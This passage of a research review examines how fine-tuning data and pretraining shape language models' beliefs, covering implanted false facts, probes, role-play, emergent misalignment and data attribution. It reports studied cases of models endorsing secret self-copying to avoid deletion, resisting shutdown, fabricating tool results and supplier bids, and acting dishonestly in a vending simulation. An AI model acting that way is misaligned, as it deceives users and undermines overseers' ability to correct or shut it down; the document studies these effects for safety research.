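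The benefit also depended on the fine-tuning data. When the experimenters fine-tuned the model on the same prompts with ordinary answers, it had little advantage on the dilemmas. They describe this as a failure to bind the assistant to the persona from pretraining. A simpler possibility is that the model recognised a style, since the same language model had written both the reflections and the matching answers. An experimenter could test this by having a different model write the fine-tuning answers from the same constitution.

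It seems safe to conclude from Minder and colleagues' results that one fixed fine-tuning dataset can leave models with quite different values depending on what they were trained on beforehand. The results don't establish their more general claim that post-training "cannot install values that were not learned in pretraining". They used supervised fine-tuning on fairly small models, trained each version only once, and measured values by the probability the models gave to each option rather than by their behavior.

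*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) supports this with a different kind of text. It reports that negative discussion of AI in the pretraining corpus makes models more misaligned when a prompt describes them as an AI assistant. Adding positive stories about AI during midtraining reduced this misalignment, and the improvement lasted through post-training. This result is more encouraging than OpenAI's, but both could be right if the outcome depends on how closely the test resembles the training documents.

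### Removing knowledge from the corpus

An experimenter can also remove text about a worldview instead of adding it. In the most thorough example, O'Brien and colleagues wanted to train models that had never learned facts related to biological weapons. They compiled a list of about 6,000 technical terms and flagged any document that contained at least two of them. Their strong filter removed every flagged document, or 8.42% of the pretraining set. Their weak filter did the same for most of training, but near the end they used a small classifier to select some flagged documents to let back in.

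The filtered models scored close to chance on questions about the removed subject but roughly matched the unfiltered model on general tests. They improved after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of papers about that subject but still scored below the unfiltered model, so even this much fine-tuning didn't fully replace what they had missed in pretraining. A dataset of a few thousand answers about a creed is far smaller, so if a model fine-tuned on one shows detailed knowledge of Catholic teaching, most of that knowledge very probably came from pretraining.

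Filtering the pretraining data removed the model's knowledge of the facts but not its ability to use them when the prompt supplied them. *Deep Ignorance*, a post by EleutherAI, the research group that led the project, describes a test in which the models answered questions with or without the relevant scientific abstract in the prompt. The filtered model was close to guessing without the abstract, but did almost as well as the unfiltered one when given it. A model pretrained without any Catholic text could presumably answer questions about Catholicism in the same way if given a catechism.

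A worldview would also be harder to filter than a branch of biology. Few people write about viruses without technical terms, but a novel can portray a devout Catholic family without naming any doctrine. Protestants and Muslims also make many of the same arguments about abortion as Catholics. EleutherAI notes that filtering seems to work for biological knowledge but not for toxicity. A persona's habits may be more like toxicity, because traces of them are spread across so much ordinary text.

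Another way to exclude knowledge is to pretrain only on text from before a given date. This needs no list of terms and should exclude every later event and movement. LLaMA 1 is an accidental example, as its web data predate ChatGPT. But some later text gets in, because a scanned book may include a modern introduction and a web page may have changed since its listed date. Ideas can also be much older than their names. The word "vegan" dates from 1944, so training text up to 1930 would not contain it but could include Shelley's 1813 essay against eating meat. Training on the outputs of a present-day teacher model could also reintroduce modern attitudes.

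A date limit also changes far more than the worldview under test. A model trained only on old books has less text to learn from, so it may fail a test because it is less capable overall. A control trained on the same amount of text from all periods would fix that, but only the control's training data would include text written after the cut-off, and the experimenter couldn't tell which part of that text caused a difference in results.

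## How can a learned view be told apart from a recited or acted one?

Suppose a model fine-tuned on the river religion says that rivers are persons. It may be reciting a sentence it learned to give in reply to questions like those in its training data. It may be acting, answering as a believer would but dropping the claim when a user asks what is really true. Or it may use the claim as knowledge, like the fact that water runs downhill, and rely on it in a flood plan when nobody has mentioned religion.

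All three models could score well on a test of stated opinions. The difference between them matters for leakage because a model can recite or act out a view after learning little from the fine-tuning data. A model that acts has to learn what to say, but it already learned from pretraining how believers talk. But a firmly held claim can also come from pretraining, so testing how deeply a model holds a view doesn't by itself show where the view came from.

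### Belief depth

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) define belief depth as how much an implanted fact behaves like knowledge from ordinary pretraining. They look for generality (the model uses the fact in distantly related tasks), robustness (the model still holds to the fact when challenged), and internal representations that resemble those of true statements.

Researchers gave 24 false facts to Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using three methods. The first was prompting, for which another model wrote 20 system prompts meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the best. The second was mechanistic editing, which changes the parameters that link a subject to an object, for instance so that cake baking is linked to 450°F instead of 350°F. The third was synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF).

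The generality tests used tasks that involved the false fact indirectly. For the baking claim, the model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at the claimed temperature. An LLM judge decided whether each answer fitted the false version of the fact or the true one. Prompted and SDF models both used most of the false facts in such tasks, while mechanistically edited models largely failed to.

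The robustness tests distinguished prompted models from SDF models. The experimenters told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the error in a text based on the false fact, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the false fact. SDF models mostly kept to it, and some tried to persuade the opposing model. Longer reasoning made no consistent difference. One model noted that 350°F is common advice but still chose 450°F.

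As in the work by Wang and colleagues, SDF was much less effective for facts that contradict basic knowledge. The model trained on the inverse cube law again used it in physics problems but rejected it when asked to criticise a text, which looks more like acting than belief. The depth of an implanted belief depends on pretraining as well as on the new documents, since the probability the original model assigned to a false fact predicted how well SDF would implant it, with r² near 0.6 on most tests.

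Another comparison shows why direct questions can't detect recitation. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. Models trained on paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions about as well as models trained on varied documents, but did much worse on the distant tasks.

Distant tasks also have a weakness, because narrow training can make a model bring up the subject it was trained on everywhere. A model trained on a false claim about a drug mentioned that drug when a user asked about careers in health policy. Mixing ordinary web text into the training data reduced the problem. Models named the implanted fact about as often when asked what true information they had recently learned as when asked what false information they had learned. Mentioning a fact is therefore poor evidence of believing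 it. A Gramenist model that talks about grass in every answer would need the same check.

### How a linear probe works

A linear probe reduces a model's activations to a single number. If x is the list of activations at the last token of a statement, the probe computes

p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b)).

The experimenter trains the probe on many statements known to be true or false, adjusting the weights w and the constant b, but not the model, so that p is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. If the probe then works on subjects that weren't in its training data, w probably marks a direction that separates true statements from false ones in general.

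Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on general knowledge and applied it to the implanted facts. They counted a fact as believed when the probe rated the false version as true and the true version as false. Both prompting and SDF produced this result for most facts outside the egregious group. But the prompted models were the ones that abandoned the implanted facts when challenged, so a probe reading alone can overstate belief.

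In a harder test, which they call adversarial probing, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model. The test also included 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out. The probe caught most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all the events implanted by synthetic document finetuning (SDF) that were dated after the model's knowledge cutoff, and three of the five dated before it.

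A detectable difference doesn't necessarily mean that the model disbelieves what it was taught. The synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probe may have picked up traces of those. The implanted true facts partly control for this, because the model also learned them from synthetic documents and the probe still had to classify them as true.

Probe readings can also change during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, told Gemma 3 27B that it was opposite day and showed it two reversed answers. Their probe then rated false answers as more factual than true ones. They added opposite-day examples to its training data and retrained it, so that it would track facts instead of expected answers. When they replayed a conversation about the model's own consciousness,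 readings for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but those for questions about the model's experience reversed, even though Gemma hadn't written any of the conversation. A story clearly framed as science fiction had a much weaker effect.

These reversals suggest that a probe partly measures what counts as true in the current conversation. An experimenter should therefore probe a creed-trained model with an empty prompt as well as in conversation. Moral doctrines are also harder to probe, because a claim like "damming a river enslaves it" has no agreed answer to score the probe against. Slocum and colleagues tested isolated facts, and they list connected belief systems and moral beliefs as future work.

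### When ten examples beat fine-tuning

The post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* shows how easily a model that is only acting can pass a belief test. Its author fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 10,000 documents claiming that honey spoils quickly because of its sugar. The author then prompted the original model to try to match the fine-tuned model's results on four of the tests from Wang and colleagues' work on SDF.

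Stating the false fact in the prompt did poorly on three of the four tests. The author then added ten examples, each pairing a false statement with an answer that went along with it. Examples based on common misconceptions, such as that the Great Wall is visible from space, helped on some tests. With absurd examples, such as that the Pacific Ocean is smaller than Lake Superior, the prompted model outscored the fine-tuned one on all four tests, apparently because the examples made it clear that the task was to play along. When explicitly told to pretend, the prompted model scored 100% on every test, and it stayed close to that under two further system prompts meant as stress tests.

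Nobody would say that a model told to pretend believes what it says, so the author treats its high score as a false positive. If ten examples in a prompt can teach a model to pretend, several thousand fine-tuning examples presumably could too, though the result doesn't show that the fine-tuned model was pretending.

Slocum and colleagues later ran the pretending test. Their pretender also did well on simple questions, but its score fell sharply when they told it to scrutinise its reasoning, whereas SDF models mostly kept their beliefs. This is good evidence that SDF models aren't just pretending. However, the honey pretender had passed its stress tests, so the result may depend on how the challenge is worded.

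The honey post also describes an attempt to find a test that a model would fail if it were only acting. Such a model might drop the role if keeping it would hurt the user, so the author implanted the claim that bleach is a good sports drink and asked questions as a user who planned to drink it. The results didn't match the prediction. A commenter noted that the fine-tuned model had scored low even on the basic belief questions, so it may never have learned the claim. The commenter suggested using a claim that is harmless alone and dangerous only in combination, such as that uranium is lighter than air, and asking whether it is safe to jump off a building on a uranium surfboard.

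*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* used harm in a similar way. It fine-tuned the model on documents saying that a claim is false but that Qwen3 believes it. The model adopted harmless claims fairly often and harmful ones much less often, whereas a model that had only learned what the documents said would have rejected them all. The same information in a prompt had no such effect. Documents can therefore make a model act on a belief by describing the model's character, without presenting the belief as true. Gramenist answers written in a believer's voice could work partly in this way.

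We have no independent record of a model's beliefs with which to settle these cases. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether synthetic document finetuning (SDF) has worked requires essentially the same methods as checking whether any model has a particular belief.

### Facts supplied in the prompt

Sutradhar and Roger trained one model to believe any fact placed in a tag. They counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the fact and never cited the tag or prompt as its source. On simple questions about facts the model hadn't trained on, the rate of such answers rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 other facts and 0.86 after 10,000.

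The rule about citing sources accounts for much of the original model's low score. In a smaller run, 30% of the original model's answers went along with the false fact, but only 8% did so without citing the prompt. People cite books they believe, so citing a source doesn't necessarily show doubt.

The trained Qwen3-8B model answered questions about consequences and made rough numerical estimates almost as well as models that had each been fine-tuned on a single fact, except for events after its cutoff. It fell further behind them when a question took the true fact for granted or when a user twice told the model that it was wrong.

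Evidence from the model's activations was more favourable. Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle layers into the words they make more likely. When the original model processed a false fact, words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared often, but in the trained model they appeared about as rarely as for true facts. A model can apparently stop representing a claim as false and still abandon it when a user objects, as people do.

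Sutradhar and Roger also used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the fact without citing the prompt. The belief rate rose further, but the reward was almost the same as their measure of belief. They warn that the model may have learned only to stop mentioning the tag.

### Does a model believe the character it plays?

A worldview comes with a character, so a test of role-play is closer to the Gramenist case than a test of single facts is. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested role-play in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, using ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. For each, they wrote 120 false statements that the person would have believed, such as Darwin's view that a luminous ether carries light, and 120 on the same topics that the person would have rejected. Both sets are false by today's knowledge, so a difference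 in how a model treats them should reflect the character and not a general tolerance of falsehood.

They induced the characters with system prompts, with biographical facts in the prompt, and by fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers. They also used Open Character Training, which teaches a model to prefer in-character answers to its own and then trains it on the character's descriptions of itself. For comparison, they included models with emergent misalignment from training on bad medical advice.

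To test commitment, the researchers wrote a false claim as the model's own answer, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They used a separate question to test whether the model would reason from the claim. They scaled the probe's scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training | Probe shift towards "true" | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
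|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The model trained on 300 answers acted its character fluently. It gave the character's identity in 98% of answers but usually withdrew the character's false beliefs when challenged, often while staying in role. When challenged on the character's beliefs that are still true, it defended them 65% of the time, so it wasn't giving in to every objection. Prompting also left the probe readings nearly unchanged. This differs from the result of Slocum and colleagues, perhaps because their prompts contained arguments for one particular fact, while a prompt to be Darwin requires the model to infer what Darwin thought.

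The last row isn't directly comparable with the others because it uses different statements. Its probe shift covers only denial of historical atrocities and praise for those responsible, the two categories that moved most. The behavioural figures appear to cover all thirteen categories. Among the models trained on 300 answers, a statement's probe score also correlated only weakly (0.21) with whether the model defended it.

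Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a persona, while emergent misalignment partly reshapes a worldview. Even if emergent misalignment does go deeper than role-play, the model can't have learned its views on atrocities from medical advice, so the material for them must have come from pretraining. The largest shift in this experiment is therefore also a clear case of leakage. Under the persona selection model, this shift would count as selecting a persona, and a probe reading of +0.28 doesn't rule that out.

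### A belief or just its tone?

A model with a gloomy tone may produce "I can't do this" without having learned any particular belief about its abilities. Wu and colleagues could test for this because three of the six beliefs they used in training were negative and three were positive. If only tone mattered, models trained on the three negative beliefs should behave alike.

When the models chose a reply with the same tone as their training, they chose the trained belief 46% to 52% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from tone alone. The exception was training on "unlovable", which raised choices of "worthless" more than choices of "unlovable".

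Two effects on other tasks depended on the particular belief. Models trained to believe they were incapable answered "I don't know" 7 to 16 percentage points more often than models trained to believe they were capable. The gap within each of the other two pairs of beliefs was at most 3 points in four of the five sets of models. Models trained to believe they were worthless were also less willing to state a need of their own. Both effects were less distinct in the Gemma models.

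Confidence, trust and giving up on hard problems depended only on tone. A researcher who trained only the incapable model and found that it gave up easily would probably have attributed this to its belief about competence, although any of the negative beliefs would have had a similar effect. The second invented religion suggested earlier as a control for Gramenism would also help here if it had the same reverent tone but different prohibitions.

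Another check suggests that some of the questionnaire result was closer to recitation. Wu and colleagues scored each reply again after a neutral opening instead of the situation it was meant to answer, then subtracted that score. In the one model they report, the shift fell from about 22 points to 6 and no longer favoured the trained belief. The model had largely come to prefer certain kinds of sentence whatever the situation. That preference doesn't explain the extra "I don't know" answers, but they didn't test whether any of the beliefs would survive contrary evidence.

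### A belief that stayed close to its subject

The experiment on AI moral status, mentioned earlier, shows that a belief can pass the depth tests and still have little effect on conduct. The experimenter trained Qwen3-32B on 6,903 documents about an invented research consortium that concludes in 2027 that certain "long-horizon" AI systems are moral persons. The model scored highly on the tests from Slocum and colleagues, and so did the original model when it was given the same information in its prompt.

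The experimenter then asked 50 questions about an AI that had stolen money from its user and claimed that it deserved payment. The fine-tuned model sided with the AI in 38% of its answers, while the original model almost never did. The prompted model sided with the AI considerably more often than the fine-tuned one did.

Longer simulated conversations gave mixed results. In an interview about AI welfare, the fine-tuned model called itself a moral person and, in one run, endorsed secretly copying itself to avoid deletion. The documents had applied the finding only to particular future systems, so the model had extended it to itself. But in five workplace scenarios, including one about deleting an AI that wanted to continue, it behaved much like the original model. In another scenario it invented the results of software tools, a behavior that had little to do with its new belief. The experimenter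 ran each scenario at most five times per model and didn't test the prompted model in any of them.

The model may have needed a cue such as "2027" or "long-horizon" to recall what it had learned. Many of the depth questions contained the phrase "long-horizon", which may partly explain its high scores. Alternatively, the belief may have been active without implying different conduct, since someone can think that workers deserve better pay without stealing on their behalf. Repeating the depth questions and the workplace scenarios with and without the cue words would help separate these explanations.

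## Can a model's views be traced to one narrow dataset?

People often confuse the claim that a dataset changed a fine-tuned model's views with the claim that the dataset contains those views. The first is a causal claim, and it is true if the model would have answered differently without the dataset, or with a matched dataset in its place. Anyone can check the second by reading the examples.

Suppose a model fine-tuned on the river religion starts generating objections to contraception, which its training answers never mention, and a matched control doesn't. The fine-tuning dataset caused the change, but the objections themselves most likely come from descriptions of real religions in the model's pretraining data.

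Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can give a model views that the dataset never states. Betley, Tan and colleagues report in *Emergent Misalignment* that a model trained on insecure code argued that AI should enslave humans, though the code expresses no opinion about humans. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that after fine-tuning on bad advice about extreme sports, 90% of a model's misaligned answers had nothing to do with sport. A model may also never adopt a view that appears throughout its training data, as with the claim that bleach is a sports drink.

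### Can a reader foresee the change?

A dataset can change a model's behaviour in ways that a careful reader of the data might not predict. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes 6,575 small datasets, each of which made a small Qwen model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, acting distressed or answering as if it lived in the nineteenth century. An LLM judge rated many of the datasets as natural as real training data. One contains everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet the model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

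Ye and colleagues then asked 25 machine-learning researchers to read some of the datasets and choose the induced behaviour from the list of eight. After excluding four people who failed an attention check, they had 168 predictions about 64 datasets. In 63% of trials, participants chose a behaviour that the dataset induced, compared with 50% for random guessing. A frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was right in 86%.

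Random guessing does so well because many datasets induce several behaviours. Ye and colleagues discovered this after the study and chose to count any of them as correct. Under the original scoring, which accepted only the intended behaviour, random guessing scored 12.5%, the researchers 21% and the model 57%.

The original scoring is probably the better test. When the model missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", a behaviour that 67% of the 64 datasets induced. Under the wider rule, someone who gave that answer every time would have scored roughly 67%, higher than the researchers did.

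Ye and colleagues think so many datasets had this effect because fine-tuning made the model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which the original often met with disclaimers or stock refusals. If so, fine-tuning on almost any answers might do the same. Their measure doesn't remove this general effect, because it compares each fine-tuned model with the original. A model fine-tuned on ordinary answers would be a better comparison.

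The researchers did better on the datasets that LLM auditors found easy, scoring 24 points above chance on the easiest group and 5 points above on the hardest. One sentence in the paper swaps these two figures, which contradicts its own conclusion. Ye and colleagues searched for datasets that would surprise people, so the results don't show how often ordinary training data has surprising effects.

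### Does the effect belong to the data?

Ye and colleagues also fine-tuned five other models on every dataset, two from Llama (1 and 3 billion parameters) and three from Qwen (4 to 14 billion). For 72% of the datasets, the behaviour rose significantly above the starting rate in all five models. The share was 85% for the nineteenth-century persona but 55% for the behaviour concerning drunk driving. Datasets with surprising effects transferred less often. Of the datasets whose behaviour every LLM auditor had guessed correctly, 84% affected all five models, compared with 53% of those whose behaviour no auditor had guessed.

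Ye and colleagues conclude that the side effects are largely properties of the data and not of one model. This is reasonable as a claim about cause, since the same examples have similar effects on different models, but that similarity doesn't rule out pretraining leakage. All six models were pretrained on large amounts of similar text, and a dataset could reliably bring out a nineteenth-century persona in each of them because that text included nineteenth-century books. Testing the shutdown datasets on a model pretrained without any text about AI would be more informative.

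### Business training and Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that training the previous model, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in standing up to adversarial agents had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty. Anthropic removed this training for Opus 4.8. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business, Opus 4.8 didn't show the same misbehaviour, but it ran the business less well because it fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals.

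This is fairly good evidence about cause, because Anthropic can inspect its own training and removed the part it suspected. However, the account gives no figures, and Opus 4.8 may have differed from Opus 4.7 in other relevant ways. It also describes the training's content in too little detail to tell whether the training rewarded lies directly or only rewarded hard bargaining that the model associated with dishonest traders. Ye and colleagues describe the cause as a business skill dataset, but Anthropic writes only of "training", in a passage about training environments.

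Other Claude models have behaved similarly. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Opus 4.6, released before Opus 4.7, avoided refunds and coordinated prices in the simulation. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), by Andon Labs, which runs the test, describes deceptive behaviour in Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, and reports that behaviour improved in Opus 4.8 but worsened in Fable 5. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 later fabricated supplier bids.

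It isn't clear whether any of these models had the same business training. If Opus 4.6 did not have it, its dishonesty had another source, and the training given to Opus 4.7 may have strengthened an existing tendency.

### Traces inside narrowly trained models

Looking inside a model might seem a more direct way to connect it with a dataset. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that this can work surprisingly well. The experimenters examined 33 models, each fine-tuned for one narrow purpose, such as believing false facts about baking, giving risky financial advice or loving cats. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text and subtracted the activations in the middle layer:

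δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(original).

They averaged this difference separately at each of the first five tokens. The text was unrelated to the fine-tuning, so one might expect the averages to contain little of interest.

They then interpreted the averages in two ways. First, they translated each average into the words it made more likely. For the financial model, these included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Second, they added the average back to the fine-tuned model's activations, at greater strength, while the model answered ordinary requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat-loving model offered a "cozy cat coffee". An LLM agent with access to both kinds of result was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

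The experimenters suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can improve its predictions by favouring words about baking in every context. Removing the trace made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting their training data and better at predicting unrelated text, which is consistent with overfitting. Mixing unrelated pretraining-style text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace, but in some cases the model then learned the intended behaviour less well. The experimenters can't be sure that mixing removes every such artefact.

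The trace is much more useful for finding out what a model was trained on than where a view came from. The words recovered from the financial model are about investing, and they don't explain why such a model also gives misaligned answers on other subjects. That broader misalignment probably draws on pretraining.

The results also suggest caution about treating narrowly tuned models as small versions of commercial ones. Companies fine-tune on very varied data, so their models may have no constant lean towards a single subject. Such a lean might explain why some narrowly trained models bring up their subject even in unrelated conversations. The ordinary questions in 1a3orn's Gramenist mixture probably reduced the lean, but nobody has measured it in that model. Adding ordinary answers also nearly eliminated the shift in opinions caused by training on right-leaning economics data.

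### Is it the content or just the oddness?

A dataset might change a model's views just because it is strange. In *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* (2025), J Bostock fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano on 200 harmless answers with a scatological theme. For example, "Dog poo" is the answer to a question about what you might find on a pavement. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the answers, and a separate instance of Claude found nothing harmful in them. Subliminal learning was an unlikely explanation for any effect, because the teacher and student came from different model families.

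Bostock then asked the model eight questions from the original work on emergent misalignment, 200 times each. Most answers were fine, but a few were harmful. One was a wish for instructions on hacking into a government database, and another encouraged the user to mix household cleaning products.

Owain Evans, one of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment, replied that even fine-tuning on benign data can make a model give misaligned answers to these questions 1% to 2% of the time. He suggested training a control on the same questions with ordinary answers. Bostock did so, and the control gave fewer harmful answers.

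Bostock pointed out that the control had its own problem, because it doesn't separate the effect of the answers' theme from the effect of how much the model changed. Loss measures how unexpected the training text is to the model. It started at about 6 nats on the scatological data and about 3 on the ordinary data, and finished near 1 on both. A loss of 6 nats means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 0.25% (e⁻⁶), while 3 nats means about 5%. The scatological model therefore had to change considerably more to fit its data.

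Other readers proposed several explanations. People who answer "dog poo" may be more likely than average to say other objectionable things, so the training selects a more chaotic character. The model may know from pretraining how chatbots normally talk, and treat these answers as a sign that it isn't playing a normal chatbot. Or its representations of normal and aligned behaviour may overlap, so training that pushes it away from one also partly pushes it away from the other. One commenter noted that two nearly opposite mechanisms had both seemed plausible to the people proposing them, which is a good reason not to accept an explanation just because it seems plausible.

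A follow-up experiment suggests that oddness alone doesn't explain the harmful answers. *Will Non Dual Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment* kept the scatological theme but rewrote the answers in the language of non-dualism, the view that the self and the world aren't separate. In this version, excrement on the pavement "is the same awareness that appears as the walker". The new answers were less expected, with a higher starting loss of about 7 nats, but the trained model gave fewer harmful answers. If unexpectedness alone caused the harm, it should have given at least as many.

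This result has limits too. A commenter suggested that the model had learned the non-dual style, a much larger change, and had barely learned the scatological theme. The style also makes harmful answers unlikely. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model replied that all power is illusion. That reply gets a low harm score but is weak evidence of how the model would behave on a practical task.

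*Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* describes a related experiment. Its author had a model add swearing to helpful answers without changing the advice, then used two models to filter out answers with other problems. The model fine-tuned on the remaining answers misbehaved, but in a different way from models trained on insecure code. Both datasets are unusual for an assistant, so unusualness alone can't explain why the results differed.

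The most likely reading of these small experiments is that the oddness of the training answers affects how much a model changes, while their content and style affect how it behaves afterward. One could test this by training another model on polite answers that are as unexpected as the scatological ones, such as answers that mention hats at every opportunity. If the starting losses matched and only the scatological model gave harmful answers, the theme would probably be the cause. Starting losses should also be matched when testing an invented creed, because a control dataset about everyday subjects will usually have a lower starting loss than answers about the Eternal Blade.

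### How predictable is the spread?

Researchers may be able to predict how far a known behaviour will spread, even when they cannot foresee which behaviours a dataset will induce. Mukherjee and colleagues studied unsafe advice and sycophancy in five models from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Falcon families. They trained each model on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often these behaviours appeared on that subject and on others, such as do-it-yourself repairs.

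They found an approximately straight line after converting both rates with the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution:

Φ⁻¹(rate on new subject) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(rate on trained subject).

If α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe answers to half of the medical questions should give them to about 31% of the repair questions. If the medical rate rises to 84%, the predicted repair rate rises to 54%.

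Each pair of training and test subjects has its own line, but the line for a given pair was mostly similar across the five models. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line on four models and used it to predict the fifth, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice (1 would be perfect prediction). There were exceptions, such as training on extreme sports and testing on medicine, where the slope was 0.16 in OLMo and between 0.39 and 0.66 in the other four.

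Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the amount of regularisation mostly moved models along the same line, reducing the spread mainly by weakening what the model learned about the original subject. Changing which layers could learn changed the slope. In the medical example, training only the first three layers gave a slope of 0.63, while training only the last three gave 0.37. Training only the last three could therefore produce equally unsafe behaviour on medicine with less spread to repairs. Sycophancy spread about equally in both setups.

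This complicates any claim about how much of a model's outlook comes from a dataset. The same medical answers can have narrow or broad effects depending on which parameters the experimenter allows to change. The line also works only for a behaviour that someone has already thought to measure, and only after measurements on other models. It wouldn't have given anyone a reason to check a model trained on insecure code for opinions about enslaving humans.

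The shared line might reflect associations that all five models learned in pretraining, or just how similar the subjects are. Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments don't distinguish between these explanations because they varied the fine-tuning but not the pretraining data.

### What data attribution measures

Data-attribution methods try to trace a model's behaviour back to individual training examples. The basic idea is to ask how the model would have answered if one example had been missing. Let f be the log-probability of the answer we want to explain, such as a refusal to write the hydroelectric brochure. The score of a training example z is

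score(z) = f(model trained on everything) − f(model trained on everything except z).

A positive score means the example made the refusal more likely. Retraining a large model for every example would take too much computation, so researchers use approximations. One is to retrain a model on many random subsets of the data and estimate each example's average effect. Another is to use gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would affect a result. If training on z changes the parameters in a way that makes the refusal more likely, z gets a high score.

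A high score is evidence that a training example helped cause an answer, but the opinion in that answer may have come from elsewhere. If the model trained on old bird names says that women shouldn't vote, some of the names may have high scores for that answer. Those scores could be accurate, because the model would have given a modern answer without those examples, even though it learned the opinion itself in pretraining.

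If a researcher scores only the fine-tuning data, the highest-scoring example will inevitably come from that data. Scoring pretraining documents too helps, but repetition can still hide their contribution. When thousands of pages describe the same nineteenth-century attitude, removing one changes almost nothing, so each page scores close to zero even though the model learned the attitude from them collectively.

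Scoring whole groups of documents avoids this problem, but the groups' separate contributions may not add up to their combined effect. Suppose a model refuses 60% of forbidden requests if it was pretrained on a set of religious texts and then fine-tuned on a particular dataset, 5% if it was trained on only one of the two, and none if it was trained on neither. Removing either the texts or the dataset lowers the rate by 55 points, so their contributions add up to 110 points, more than the full 60. Most of the refusals required both, so there is no uniquely correct way to divide them between the two sources.

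### Repeated runs and questions chosen afterwards

A claim about what a dataset does also depends on whether training on it again gives the same result. Ye and colleagues report that some of their datasets did not reproduce their side effect in a second fine-tuning run. Their selection process may have kept some datasets whose first run showed the effect by chance. A second, stronger LLM judge scored the 9,119 candidates, and 6,575 were kept. But that judge scored stored answers from the same trained models, so it could correct the first judge's mistakes but not show whether a new run would behave similarly. The tests on five other models are more reassuring because they required new training.

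Asking a single model more questions doesn't solve this. If σ is the standard deviation between training runs, p the rate of the behaviour, R the number of runs and n the number of independent answers from each, the standard error is roughly

√(σ²/R + p(1 − p)/(Rn)).

Suppose the average rate is 30% and the standard deviation between runs is 6 percentage points. With 400 answers from one run, the standard error is about 6.4 points, and 4,000 answers reduce it only to 6.0. Taking 100 answers from each of four runs reduces it to about 3.8. An experimenter who can collect a fixed number of answers should therefore usually spread them over several runs, although this requires more training.

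The choice of questions can mislead in a similar way. In the non-dual experiment, only two of the eight questions, about making a quick buck and being fed up with a husband, produced high harm scores. After seeing the results, the researcher called these two the least interesting. That may be fair, but setting them aside makes the model look safer. If each of eight independent questions has a 5% chance of showing a false effect, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. A researcher who picks the most striking question afterwards will therefore often find an effect to report even when the dataset had none.

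Terry avoided this by registering the political questions before training on the sports teams. Ye and colleagues changed their scoring rule after their human study ended, but published the results under both rules, so readers can see how much the change mattered.
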